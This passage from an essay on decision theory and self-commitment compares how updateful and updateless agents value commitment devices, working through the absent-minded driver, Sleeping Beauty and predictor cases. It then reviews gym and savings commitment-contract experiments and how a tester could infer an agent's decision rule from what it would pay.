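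The two accounts differ on how much the agent should pay, before it names a box, for a ban on swapping. On Gallow's account, the agent foresees an average loss of $60 that the ban would prevent, so it should pay up to $60. On Schwarz's account, a perfect predictor has already foreseen whether the agent will swap. If she foresaw a swap, swapping loses $60 and keeping the box loses $100. If she foresaw that the agent would keep the box, swapping gains $40 and keeping it gains nothing. Swapping is $40 better either way, so the agent should refuse the ban even if it is free. An agent's willingness to pay for the swap therefore doesn't tell us whether it would want the ban.

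### Eve without a predictor

Unlike all of these cases, Satan's Apple does not require someone who can forecast the agent's choices. Meacham notes that Eve takes every piece and is expelled under either CDT or EDT, provided she regards each choice as independent of the rest. Either kind of agent would then pay nearly 10 units for the device that stops her after a hundred pieces.

A CDT or EDT Eve would pay much less for the device if she thought her choices were linked. A CDT Eve refuses the first piece, and ends up with nothing, if she believes that taking it will cause her to take all the others and that refusing it will cause her to refuse them. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that an EDT Eve need only believe that her choices tend to be alike. Either would then pay up to nearly 1 unit for the device, because it would let her eat most of the apple safely.

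Without such a link, an ordinary resolution to stop after a million pieces won't help, because the next piece will look just as attractive as the last. The device also has to work perfectly. Suppose it leaves an independent one-in-ten-million chance that Eve will take each later piece. Over infinitely many offers, she is virtually certain to take infinitely many pieces, so the device is useless.

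Arntzenius and colleagues contrast her with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent and might say "0" every time. But if he can form an intention to say "1" each time, he needs no commitment device, because nothing will ever tempt him to abandon that intention.

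A variant of the case, meant to make Eve's fate easier to accept, replaces her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. They all care only about Eve's interests, and each can see that his piece will do her good whatever the others advise, so they all say yes and she is expelled. This counts against Schwarz's claim that people with a shared aim can't produce a tragedy of the commons. But the result may depend on there being infinitely many advisers, so Schwarz could still be right about Gallow's case, which has only two choices.

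### Pumps that foresight defeats

An agent that looks ahead can avoid many sequential money pumps without changing its decision rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a simpler scheme in which the seller sells a box and then offers to undo the sale for a small fee. A CDT buyer who has paid $1 for a box he now values at $0.75 would pay up to $0.25 to undo the purchase, so he would be certain to lose the fee over the two trades. But if he knows that the second offer is coming, he can see that he would return whichever box he bought and lose the fee, so he doesn't buy.

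This buyer follows the same rule as the one who pays $0.20 on Monday. The seller succeeds on Monday because she offers the way out before the sale, when looking ahead makes him willing to pay for it. A naive buyer who expects to decline the boxes on Tuesday turns down Monday's offer, but he can still buy a box and then pay to return it. Both buyers are CDT agents, but they avoid different money pumps.

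Foresight can also save an agent from some infinite series of offers. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man who pays a Russian bank a million dollars for an endless series of deals. In each deal, he receives ten numbered roubles and must burn the lowest-numbered one he holds. Every deal leaves him nine roubles richer, but after infinitely many he has burned every rouble. His mistake was to judge each deal without considering the later ones he would accept. If he had foreseen the outcome, he would have kept his million dollars.

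Looking ahead helps when the agent can see an earlier offer that it would do better to refuse. The buyer can refuse the box because he knows he will return it. Gallow's agent has no such offer to refuse, since it will want to swap whichever box it names. Eve can foresee that she will be expelled, but she can't work backwards from the last piece because there isn't one, and refusing any single piece won't prevent her expulsion.

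A tester could make even a buyer who looks ahead lose money by hiding the offer to take back the box until he has bought it. Oesterheld and Conitzer rightly insist that the buyer know all the rules, because losing money on terms he wasn't told about is weak evidence of a fault in how he decides.

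## The absent-minded driver and updateful agents that need no device

An agent may also want to drop its plan because it is forgetful, even without a predictor or an endless series of offers. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home on the highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth $0 to him. The second takes him home, worth $4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth $1. The paper gives these payoffs as utilities, which are treated here as dollars. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

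If he can only plan to exit or to continue, he can't get home, because a driver who plans to exit turns off at the first exit. His best plan is to continue, for $1. But when he reaches an exit, having planned to continue, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off seems worth ½ × $4 = $2. If he expects himself to turn off, though, he must be at the first exit, and he would rather continue.

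He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

V(p) = p(1 − p) × $4 + p² × $1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth $4/3, or about $1.33. An updateless driver does this at any exit he comes to.

### Second thoughts at the exit

When an updateful driver reaches an exit, he first estimates how likely it is to be the first or the second. Piccione and Rubinstein's main method is to count visits. Over many nights of following the best plan, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 3/5. In general, if he drives past an exit with probability p, the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + p).

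Suppose he also assumes that whatever probability he picks now is the one he will use if he comes to another exit. If a is his probability of being at the first exit, continuing with probability p is worth

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = (7a − 3)/(6a). With a = 3/5, this gives p = 1/3, half of what he planned. But a driver who continues only a third of the time is at the first exit with probability 3/4, and that belief makes p = 1/2 the best choice. His choice and his belief agree only at p = 4/9, where the drive is worth $32/27, or about $1.19.

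If he foresees this in the bar, he will pay up to 4/3 − 32/27 = 4/27 of a dollar, about 15 cents, for a gadget that makes the random choice and turns the wheel as he planned. A naive driver, who does not foresee it, will pay nothing. If he then revises the plan once, to p = 1/3, and does not reconsider it, he averages only $1.

The usual guarantee that an expected-utility maximiser can carry out its best plan doesn't apply to the absent-minded driver, because he may make the same observation twice in one night. His action at one exit affects the value of his action at the other, and his policy affects how many exits he reaches. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that in standard decision theory a state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's act, whereas being at the second exit depends on what the driver did at the first.

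The 15 cents is evidence of updating only if the driver already has a die and the gadget doesn't help him tell which exit he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids to memory, and a tester should too, because a gadget that counted exits would get the driver home every time. Even an updateless driver would pay up to $4 − $4/3, or about $2.67, for it. He would also pay up to 33 cents for a die if he had no other way to randomise.

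### Deciding about one exit at a time

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but don't conflict. On their analysis, a driver at an exit chooses only his action there and takes his action at the other exit as given.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and so thinks he is at the first with probability 3/5. Turning off is worth 2/5 × $4 = $1.60. Continuing is worth

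3/5 × (1/3 × $4 + 2/3 × $1) + 2/5 × $1 = $1.60.

He is indifferent between turning off and driving on, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other probability of continuing is stable. If he expected to continue more often than planned at the other exit, he would rather turn off here, and if he expected to continue less often, he would rather drive on. He has formed a belief about where he is and judged each act by it, yet he would pay nothing in the bar to be bound to the plan.

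For any p, continuing is better than turning off by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Multiplying this by 1 + p, the average number of exits he reaches, gives 4 − 6p, the slope of V. A change at a single exit therefore looks worthwhile to him only when a small change in the same direction would have improved the plan beforehand. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves the same relation for all finite decision problems with forgetting, building on work by Piccione and Rubinstein and by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

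It may still seem suspicious that the driver's probabilities move when he has learned nothing. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept in *The Forgetful Passenger* that absent-mindedness can have this effect. In their example, a car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits it reaches. Before the trip, a passenger thinks the car has a 1/4 chance of leaving at the second exit. When he reaches an exit and can't tell which it is, he raises this to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 if he weights each exit by how often the car reaches it. He does so although he always knew he would reach an exit. He has nothing to decide, so the shift can't be a failure to keep to a plan.

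Piccione and Rubinstein find it less obvious that the driver should hold his other act fixed. He has the same thoughts at both exits, so he might expect to repeat any new idea he has now. They see some appeal in both ways of reasoning and think neither is universally valid. A driver who can reset his rule for the rest of the night has more power over his later acts than one who decides exit by exit, and this extra power costs him 15 cents.

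### Beliefs and decision rules in pairs

An alternative to counting visits is to keep the original probability of each way the night could go and divide it equally among the exits the driver would reach that night. A driver who does this and follows the best plan thinks he is at the first exit with probability 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3. Writers call this method "halving" and counting visits "thirding", after the answers they give in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. The table shows the probability of continuing at which each kind of driver settles and the most he would pay for the gadget.

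| What the driver thinks his choice settles | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| This exit only (CDT) | 0.667, pays $0 | 0.743, pays 2 cents |
| This exit and any later one | 0.444, pays 15 cents | 0.500, pays 8 cents |
| Evidence of his choice at both exits, past and future (EDT) | 0.528, pays 6 cents | 0.667, pays $0 |

All six drivers are updateful, but the CDT driver who counts visits and the EDT driver who halves have no use for a commitment device. An EDT driver who counts visits gives too much weight to nights on which he reaches both exits. He weights them more because they contain more exits, and then again because he credits his present choice with what happens at both.

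In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Halfers think she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, and thirders think she should give it 1/3.

Suppose that each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $w on heads and loses $1 on tails. On Sunday, a policy of accepting is worth ½ × w − ½ × 2, because she loses twice on tails, so she should want to accept only if w is above 2. When she wakes, a CDT thirder values the bet at w/3 − 2/3, and an EDT halfer, who expects to choose the same way on both days, values it at w/2 − 1. Both accept only if w is above 2. A CDT halfer values the bet at w/2 − 1/2 and accepts if w is above 1. An EDT thirder values it at w/3 − 4/3 and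 accepts only if w is above 4.

Piccione and Rubinstein use a case with this structure to argue against halving. With a prize of $1.10, their decision maker accepts every time and loses 45 cents on average, so on Sunday a CDT halfer would pay up to 45 cents for a contract to refuse. With a prize of $3, an EDT thirder would pay up to 50 cents for a contract to accept.

Tewolde and colleagues credit several philosophers and computer scientists with working out these pairings, among them R. A. Briggs in 2010. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Vincent Conitzer shows that in additive games, where the total payoff is the sum of what Beauty wins at each waking, a thirder always maximises her expected payoff as judged beforehand, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. But he warns against inferring beliefs from such games in general, because a strange choice may have nothing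 to do with the beliefs. The 45-cent fee, for example, shows that the buyer's beliefs and decision rule don't fit together, but not which of them is at fault.

Schwarz would blame neither. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer's betting losses don't show that she is irrational, because her situation resembles Newcomb's problem. A CDT halfer expects to profit from accepting now whatever she does at the other waking, just as a CDT agent expects to profit from taking the second box. This is a fair defence of her bets, but she would still pay for the contract on Sunday, as the CDT agent pays for the lock.

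Philosophers still disagree about what Beauty should believe. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that thirding fits ordinary Bayesian updating and doesn't expose Beauty to a series of bets that guarantees a loss. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) gives a new argument against one school of halfers, based on what Beauty should believe while dreaming.

### When the pairings fail

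The EDT halfer's fee is not zero in every variant. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Conitzer constructs bets that guarantee a loss for EDT agents, whether they are halfers or thirders. These agents lose because they treat their choice in one situation as evidence of their choice in another that looks different but is otherwise symmetrical.

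A simplified version uses coloured rooms. On heads, Beauty wakes once in a white room and once in a black one. On tails, she wakes once in a grey room and once in a room that is white or black with equal probability. When she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that the probability of heads is 2/3. In white and black rooms, she can take a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $3 on tails. An EDT Beauty expects to accept in the black room if she accepts in the white one, so she values accepting at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents. On Sunday, she values the same policy at 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3, or −50 cents.

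She would therefore pay up to 50 cents on Sunday for a contract that binds her to refuse. If a bookmaker instead sells her a Sunday bet that wins $2.75 on tails and loses $2.25 on heads, she takes that too and ends up 25 cents poorer however the coin lands. A CDT Beauty values the bet in the white room at 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3 = −33 cents and turns it down.

A different weakness of CDT with thirding is that a plan can be stable without being the best one. Tewolde and colleagues show that the best plan is always stable under EDT with halving, and that every plan stable under EDT with halving is also stable under CDT with thirding, but neither statement holds in reverse. In their example, the agent wins 5 if it chooses L, then R at a second moment it can't tell apart from the first, and then X. It wins 1 if it chooses R straight away and then Y. A third option at the first stage, C, wins nothing.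 The agent's best plan is to toss a coin between L and R each time and then choose X, which is worth 5/4.

An agent that habitually chooses C, and is ready to choose X, gets nothing. A CDT agent sees no gain in departing from C just once, because it takes two departures to win the 5. An EDT halfer would abandon C, but can still get stuck on R and Y, which is worth 1. If they expected to keep these habits, the CDT agent would pay up to 5/4 for a device that enforced the best plan, and the EDT halfer up to 1/4. Neither would need the device if it adopted that plan at the outset, because it would then have no reason to leave it. But Tewolde and colleagues also show that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. An agent that improves its habits in small steps could easily stop at a worse plan.

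### Predictors as copies

Newcomb's problem resembles the absent-minded driver's if the predictor simulates the agent. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the large box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The predictor is therefore right 75% of the time. As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one choice on heads and two on tails, so a thirder gives herself a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, and a halfer 1/4.

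With $1,000 in the small box, a CDT agent takes only the large box whether she is a halfer or a thirder, so she doesn't need a lock. If the small box holds $400,000, taking one box is still the better policy, worth $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both. A CDT thirder calculates the advantage of taking one box as 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,667, so she still doesn't need a lock. A CDT halfer calculates it as 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, so she takes both boxes, and beforehand would pay up to $100,000 for the lock.

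Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might think it could be the prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation. They show that suitable beliefs of this kind can make the best prior policy acceptable to CDT in many such problems, if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. When that behaviour jumps, as it would if the predictor rewarded only agents certain to take one box, in some problems no reasonable theory of such beliefs works. The beliefs can also be hard to accept. In one of their cases, a prisoner whose twin thinks much as she does has to conclude that there is a 6/7 chance she is a simulation in her twin's head.

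So an updateful agent's maximum fee for a perfect device can be zero even where its policy affects what it observes. This is clearest in problems where the agent affects its payoff elsewhere only through exact copies of itself, or repetitions of its own choice, that it can't tell from the present one. In these problems, a CDT agent that counts visits and starts from the best plan has no reason to leave it. An EDT halfer does equally well if it doesn't link its choices across different observations. Tewolde and colleagues expect AI systems to meet such problems more often than people do, because users run many instances of the same program and a developer may require a system to delete what it has learned.

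Even watching the agent choose won't reveal its decision rule in these cases. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI systems and teams should judge a change of act by its effect on the plan's value as assessed before the start, even if they can change only one act at a time. A driver built that way wouldn't need to know which exit he was at, and would continue two times in three, like the CDT thirder. A tester could tell the two apart by going back to Omega's announced coin toss, with a predictor that runs no copies of the agent. Only the CDT thirder would want a contract before the scan there, provided it didn't identify with the prediction.

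## Gym contracts and the demand for commitment among people

Economists have studied the demand for commitment by offering people contracts to exercise more, save more or drink less. Many of these people depart from their plans even though they face no predictor and keep their memories. They do so because they mind an effort or sacrifice more as it gets closer.

Robert Strotz analysed this problem in the 1950s. Someone whose preferences shift in this way makes a plan and abandons it when the time comes. If he foresees this, he has a reason to restrict his own later choices. Economists later also took signing a commitment contract as evidence that a person expects to abandon her plans, because someone who expects to keep to them gains nothing from a contract that only removes options or adds penalties. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, counted thirty-three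 studies of how many people take up such contracts and reported that economists commonly read take-up as proof that people know about their own inconsistency.

The usual model is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. A person gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies everything later by the same factor β, which is below 1. Over a few days, ordinary discounting hardly matters, so her utility today is

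U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …).

Present bias is economists' term for the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Suppose that Nora multiplies all future costs and benefits by 0.7 (her β), and that going to the gym tomorrow would cost her $8 in effort and bring her $10 in better health the day after. Today, she values going at 0.7 × (−$8 + $10) = $1.40, so she plans to go. Tomorrow, the effort will be immediate and the benefit still a day away, so she will value going at −$8 + 0.7 × $10 = −$1 and stay at home.

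If Nora foresees that she will skip the gym, V(best) is $1.40 and V(expected) is zero, so she would pay up to $1.40 today for a device that gets her to go. She would agree to pay $2 if the bill came on the same day as the benefit, because she would discount the bill too. If she is naive, she expects to go anyway and would pay nothing.

Many people are partly naive, meaning that they know they have a present bias but underestimate it. If Nora believes that her factor tomorrow will be β̃, she expects to go as long as $10 × β̃ is more than $8. With a β̃ of 0.85, she knows she is biased but thinks the bias is too mild to keep her at home, so she offers no more for the device than someone who believes they have no bias.

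### Changing valuations without new information

Nora's offers resemble those in the announced coin toss, where a sophisticated updateful agent pays for a contract and a naive one doesn't. A resolute Nora would also pay nothing, because she would keep to today's plan. Laboratory experiments use decision trees to sort people into these types. But Nora learns nothing between today and tomorrow, so her $1.40 can't be evidence that she conditions on what she observes. She pays because tomorrow she will value the same two outcomes differently.

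Whether an updateless Nora would pay for a gym contract depends, as it did for Ulysses, on which utilities she uses. If she keeps judging policies by today's utilities, she will go to the gym without a contract. If she switches to tomorrow's utilities when tomorrow comes, she would pay $1.40 today. Her payment alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether she pays because her utilities change or because of her decision rule.

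A tester could tell the two cases apart by changing the dates. If the benefit arrived at the same moment as the effort, Nora would value going at $2 when the time came and would need no device. Moving all the payments in the coin toss to one day would make no difference, because after tails, paying Omega would still cost the agent $100 and bring it nothing. If an agent still demands commitment when every cost and benefit falls on the same date, something other than present bias is needed to explain it.

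### Why people rarely buy commitment

Few firms sell commitment as such, although we might expect a thriving market in commitment devices if present bias is common and people are partly aware of it. The best-known exception is stickK, a website created by Ian Ayres, Dean Karlan and a student they had recruited. People do use informal devices. Laibson (2018) lists software that blocks websites, buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon, and promising three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft is late.

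Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, argues that the present-bias model itself predicts little demand for commitment when the cost of acting is uncertain. In his main example, someone has a one-hour task that can be done on any day. The effort is equally likely to cost any amount from $0 to $40, and the person learns each day's cost only that day. Each day of delay costs L = $5, roughly what a household might lose by putting off joining a pension plan with employer contributions. The person has a β of 0.7, knows it, and can set a binding deadline for the first day.

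Without a deadline, she does the task on the first day when the effort costs less than a threshold c*. At the threshold, she is indifferent between working now and waiting, which for this range of costs gives

c*² = 80βL/(2 − β).

The threshold is therefore about $14.68, and she acts on 37% of days. Her expected total cost, counting both effort and delay, is $15.97. She refuses a deadline because it would make her work on the first day however inconvenient it was, at an average cost of $20. She knows that she will procrastinate, but this adds only 97 cents to her expected total cost. Without present bias, she would act whenever the effort cost less than $20, and her expected total cost would be $15.00.

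She wants the deadline only if delay costs her between about $11 and $37 a day. Below that range she would rather wait for a convenient day, and above it she does the task at once anyway. Even within the range, a deadline saves her at most about $2. It could save her up to $8.57 if the task always cost exactly $20, so uncertainty about the task's cost removes most of the deadline's value.

Partial naivety removes most of the remaining demand for commitment. If she thinks her factor is 0.85, she wants the deadline only when delay costs between about $15 and $27 a day, and she expects it to save her at most 46 cents. Laibson guesses that the expense and trouble of setting up a contract amount to about $5, which is more than either person in this example would pay. He calls commitment a "hothouse flower" that survives only under special conditions.

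These figures illustrate the earlier formula for an imperfect device, in which the fee is the gain from binding minus the value of the flexibility lost. They also make refusals hard to interpret. A sophisticated person who is certain she will put the task off may still turn down a deadline because the flexibility she would lose is worth more to her than the gain from binding.

### Contracts for more visits and for fewer

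Laibson's argument leaves a puzzle, because experimenters often find many people willing to sign commitment contracts. Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a gym in a large city in the American Midwest. Each member chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 payable only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Members in the first two of the experiment's three waves also faced this choice with targets of 8 and 16 visits. The conditional payment could never exceed the unconditional one, so members' only apparent reason to choose it was to give themselves an incentive to go.

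Nearly half the members chose the contract that paid them only if they made 12 visits. Carrera and colleagues gave the contract to some members at random, whether or not they had wanted it. It raised average visits by 3.5 among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who hadn't. But 35% of those who had chosen the contract missed the target. A member with that chance of failing gives up $28 on average by choosing it, so the contract can be expensive even though members don't hand over any of their own money.

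The results so far resemble those of earlier experiments, and many economists would take them as evidence that people foresee their own lapses. Unusually, Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts for going to the gym less. Members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 payable only if they went 11 or fewer times, with similar offers for the other two targets.

| Target | Chose "more" | Chose "fewer" | Chose "fewer", among those who chose "more" | Chose "more", among those who chose "fewer" |
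|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% | 89% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% | 67% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% | 50% |

Nearly half of the members who signed a contract penalizing them for going to the gym fewer than 12 times also signed one penalizing them for going 12 times or more. Somebody might sign the second contract alone to exercise less, perhaps to make time for work, but accepting both penalties makes no sense as a strategy of self-control. Members who signed one contract were also more likely to sign the other, whereas a desire to go more often should have made the second contract less attractive.

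Carrera and colleagues checked several mundane explanations for the demand for "fewer" contracts. Members who expected to visit more thought they were more likely to meet the "more" target and less likely to meet the "fewer" target, even among those who signed both contracts, so they don't seem to have misread the terms. Excluding people who had failed tests of attention or comprehension lowered overall demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Most signers also weren't choosing a target they expected to meet without trying, since members who expected to exceed the "fewer" limit by two or even four visits were nearly as likely to sign as everyone else.

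A later reanalysis confirmed the main results, according to FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. That makes errors in the calculations unlikely, but it doesn't show that the pattern would recur at another gym.

### Members who knew they would stay at home

Carrera and colleagues also measured awareness in a way that didn't depend on these contracts. If a member expects to make 8 visits, raising her reward by $1 a visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would give up more than $8 for the increase, the extra is what she would pay for the added incentive to visit. This "behaviour change premium" resembles the maximum fee because it measures, in money, how much she values moving her behaviour from what she expects towards what she wants.

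With a reward of $1 a visit, members expected to make 12.92 visits on average, but they valued the reward at $18.30, which is $5.38 more than they expected to earn. Part of that difference may have come from a general liking for any incentive, so the more cautious estimate leaves out the first dollar of reward per visit. On that estimate, members would pay $1.78 for each additional visit they expected an incentive to produce, so on average they did foresee a self-control problem.

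They also underestimated it. Without any reward, they expected to make 11.5 visits in four weeks but made 7.2. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to all these figures gives an average β of 0.55 and β̃ of 0.84. If Nora had been this biased and optimistic, she would have expected to go to the gym the next day, offered nothing for a device, and then stayed at home.

Members whose premium was one standard deviation above the average were only about 3 percentage points more likely to sign the "more" contracts. The difference should have been much larger if the contracts had measured how much inconsistency members foresaw in themselves. Members who were more overoptimistic about their own attendance were also more likely to sign.

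In the experiment's second and third waves, half of the members first saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This information roughly tripled the average premium and lowered β̃ from 0.86 to 0.78, without changing the estimate of β. So the members had become more aware of their present bias without becoming more biased. Yet Carrera and colleagues report that these members' take-up of the "more" contracts fell by 8 percentage points.

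The simple test assumes the opposite. With a perfect device, greater awareness can only create demand, as when Nora stops believing that she will go without help. But the gym contract imposed a penalty, and attending could turn out to be very inconvenient on some days. A member who had just learned how rarely she went thought it more likely that she would fall short of 12 visits and lose the $80.

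### Errors, politeness and overconfidence

Random mistakes can explain a good deal of the demand. Suppose only 5% of people want a contract and everybody picks the wrong option 10% of the time. The share who choose the contract is then

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%,

and fewer than a third of them want it. The errors are symmetrical, but far more people can sign by mistake than can refuse by mistake. Carrera and colleagues think such errors are likely because it is hard to work out what a conditional payment is worth. People also differ in how large their errors are, which would explain why the same members tended to sign contracts for both more and fewer visits.

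People may also sign both contracts because they like to say yes, feel pressure to do so, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer them something useless. Of the thirty-three studies that Carrera and colleagues counted, only seventeen mentioned such confounds, and only eight discussed them in depth.

An overconfident member believes that she will reach 12 visits with or without a contract. She therefore expects to lose no money by signing, and even a slight wish to please the experimenter is enough to make her sign. She turns down the contract for fewer visits because she expects to lose money on it. Making both offers therefore identifies people who sign anything, but it doesn't distinguish her from someone who foresees her own lapses and wants help.

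In an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, 59% of participants accepted a commitment, although only 33% showed present bias in how they scheduled work. Demand fell sharply when the commitment carried a small price. But Carrera and colleagues point out that charging for a contract screens out only people whose errors in valuing it are smaller than the price. If some people overvalue a useless contract by $20, most of them will still take it at $5.

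Demand for commitment contracts may be better evidence of inconsistency once people have experience with them. Carrera and colleagues describe a study of data-entry workers by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which choosing a contract was associated with signs of inconsistency only after workers had used the contracts repeatedly. A tester should therefore give more weight to a person's later purchases than to their first.

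### Savers who set their penalties too low

Partial awareness can also lead people to buy a real commitment that is too weak. Suppose Nora can choose a penalty for skipping the gym, due on the day she would have received the benefit of going. She thinks that tomorrow she will weight later payoffs by 0.75, but she will actually weight them by 0.7. She expects to value going at −$8 + 0.75 × $10 = −$0.50, so a $1 penalty, which she expects to feel like 75 cents, looks large enough. The next day, going is worth −$1 to her and skipping is worth −$0.70, so she stays home and pays the penalty. She needed a penalty of at least $1.43.

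In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) describes an experiment she ran in the Philippines that may show this happening. She recruited 913 people in low-income areas near two branches of a rural bank. Everyone received a free savings account and a personal plan for an upcoming expense, such as school fees. Half could also open an account that bound them to fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Those who opened one chose their own penalty for defaulting, which the bank would give to charity.

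About 27% of those offered this account opened one. The offer raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos (about $10, or around three days' wages). But 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of those who defaulted did so immediately after opening the account.

A sensible saver could default because of bad luck, such as illness in the family or lost income. John thinks this doesn't explain most of the defaults, because people tended either to stop right after the opening deposit or to complete the whole plan. Random misfortunes would have spread the defaults out more. She also considers overoptimism about income, conflict within households and persuasion by the bank's marketers, so the penalties may not fully explain the defaults.

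Her measure of sophistication combined signs of present bias with people's own reports of being tempted. Among people with the same degree of bias, the more sophisticated were less likely to open the account. Those who did chose larger penalties and were less likely to default. Present bias by itself predicted defaulting but not signing up. This fits Nora's case fairly well. Someone fully aware of her bias knows that only a large penalty will work, and she may not want to risk it when her income is uncertain. Someone only partly aware of her bias thinks a small penalty will be enough.

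Failure seems to be common among people who sign commitment contracts. John lists earlier experiments in which 66% of the smokers who staked savings on quitting failed the nicotine test, and in which half of the savers who locked up their money never made a second deposit. Some contracts do help on average. Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues (2023) found in *Put a Bet on It* that offering members of a Stockholm gym contracts with financial stakes increased their visits. But contracts can help on average even if many buyers misjudged what they bought.

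Two forecasts behind such a purchase matter to a tester. The buyer expects to lapse without the device and to keep to the plan with it. The defaulters in John's study may have been right about the first and wrong about the second. The second mistake is possible with a penalty, but not with the locksmith's device in Newcomb's problem, which physically shut the small box.

### How far one signature should move belief

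We can now estimate how much a tester learns from a signature. The numbers that follow are illustrative, though they come close to the take-up of the 12-visit contracts. Suppose that 20% of members want to be bound because they foresee their own lapses. A member who wants this signs the "more" contract with probability 80%, and anyone else signs it, through error, politeness or overconfidence, with probability 40%. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a signer wants to be bound is

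(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16/0.48 = 33%.

Someone who wants to be bound is twice as likely to sign as someone who doesn't, so the signature doubles the odds that the member wants to be bound. The tester was 80% confident that the member didn't want to be bound, and should still be 67% confident of it after seeing the signature.

Now the tester offers the contract for fewer visits. Suppose 20% of the signers who want to be bound also sign this one, compared with 55% of the other signers, many of whom sign any contract they are offered.

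| What the member does | Probability if she wants to be bound | Probability if she doesn't | Resulting belief that she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs "more", before any second offer | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Signs "more" and refuses "fewer" | 64% | 18% | 47% |
| Signs both | 16% | 22% | 15% |

The second offer makes the evidence from a consistent signer nearly twice as strong. A member who signs both contracts is now less likely to want to be bound than a member picked at random. But the chance that even a consistent signer wants to be bound is slightly below half.

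The table may overstate how informative the second offer is. Carrera and colleagues found no positive association between the behaviour change premium and signing only the "more" contract. If both groups of signers refused the "fewer" contract equally often, the second offer would add no information and the belief would stay at 33%.

None of this yet bears on whether the member is updateful, because present bias can make an agent want a gym contract whether or not it conditions on evidence. If both kinds of agent are equally likely to be present-biased in this way, a tester who starts with a 50% credence that the member is updateful should stay at 50% whatever the member signs.

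Omega's announced coin toss would be a better test. Suppose a tester charges $1 for a contract to pay Omega after tails, and sophisticated updateful agents buy it 80% of the time, while updateless agents buy it by mistake 40% of the time. A purchase raises the probability that the agent is updateful from 50% to 67%. The opposite contract, which binds the agent to refuse Omega, is worth nothing to either kind of agent. If errors are as common as in the table, the probability that an agent is updateful is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.18) = 78% if it buys only the first contract and 42% if it buys both.

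These figures apply if every updateful agent is sophisticated. If half are instead naive and, like updateless agents, buy only by mistake, the 78% drops to about 69%, and an agent that refuses the first contract still has a 40% chance of being updateful.

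## Laboratory decision trees and the revision of plans

People also abandon plans when every payment falls on the same day, which rules out present bias as the cause. Some change their minds because a chance event turned out a certain way, even though they had planned for that result. Economists have used small decision trees in the laboratory to observe this and to sort people into naive, sophisticated and resolute planners.

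### A certain £30 or a chance of £50

Many people prefer a certain £30 to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. An expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, choosing the certain £30 means that u(£30) > 0.8 × u(£50). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(£30) > 0.2 × u(£50), so the maximiser would also prefer the 25% chance of £30. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, because it appears when both chances of winning shrink in the same ratio.

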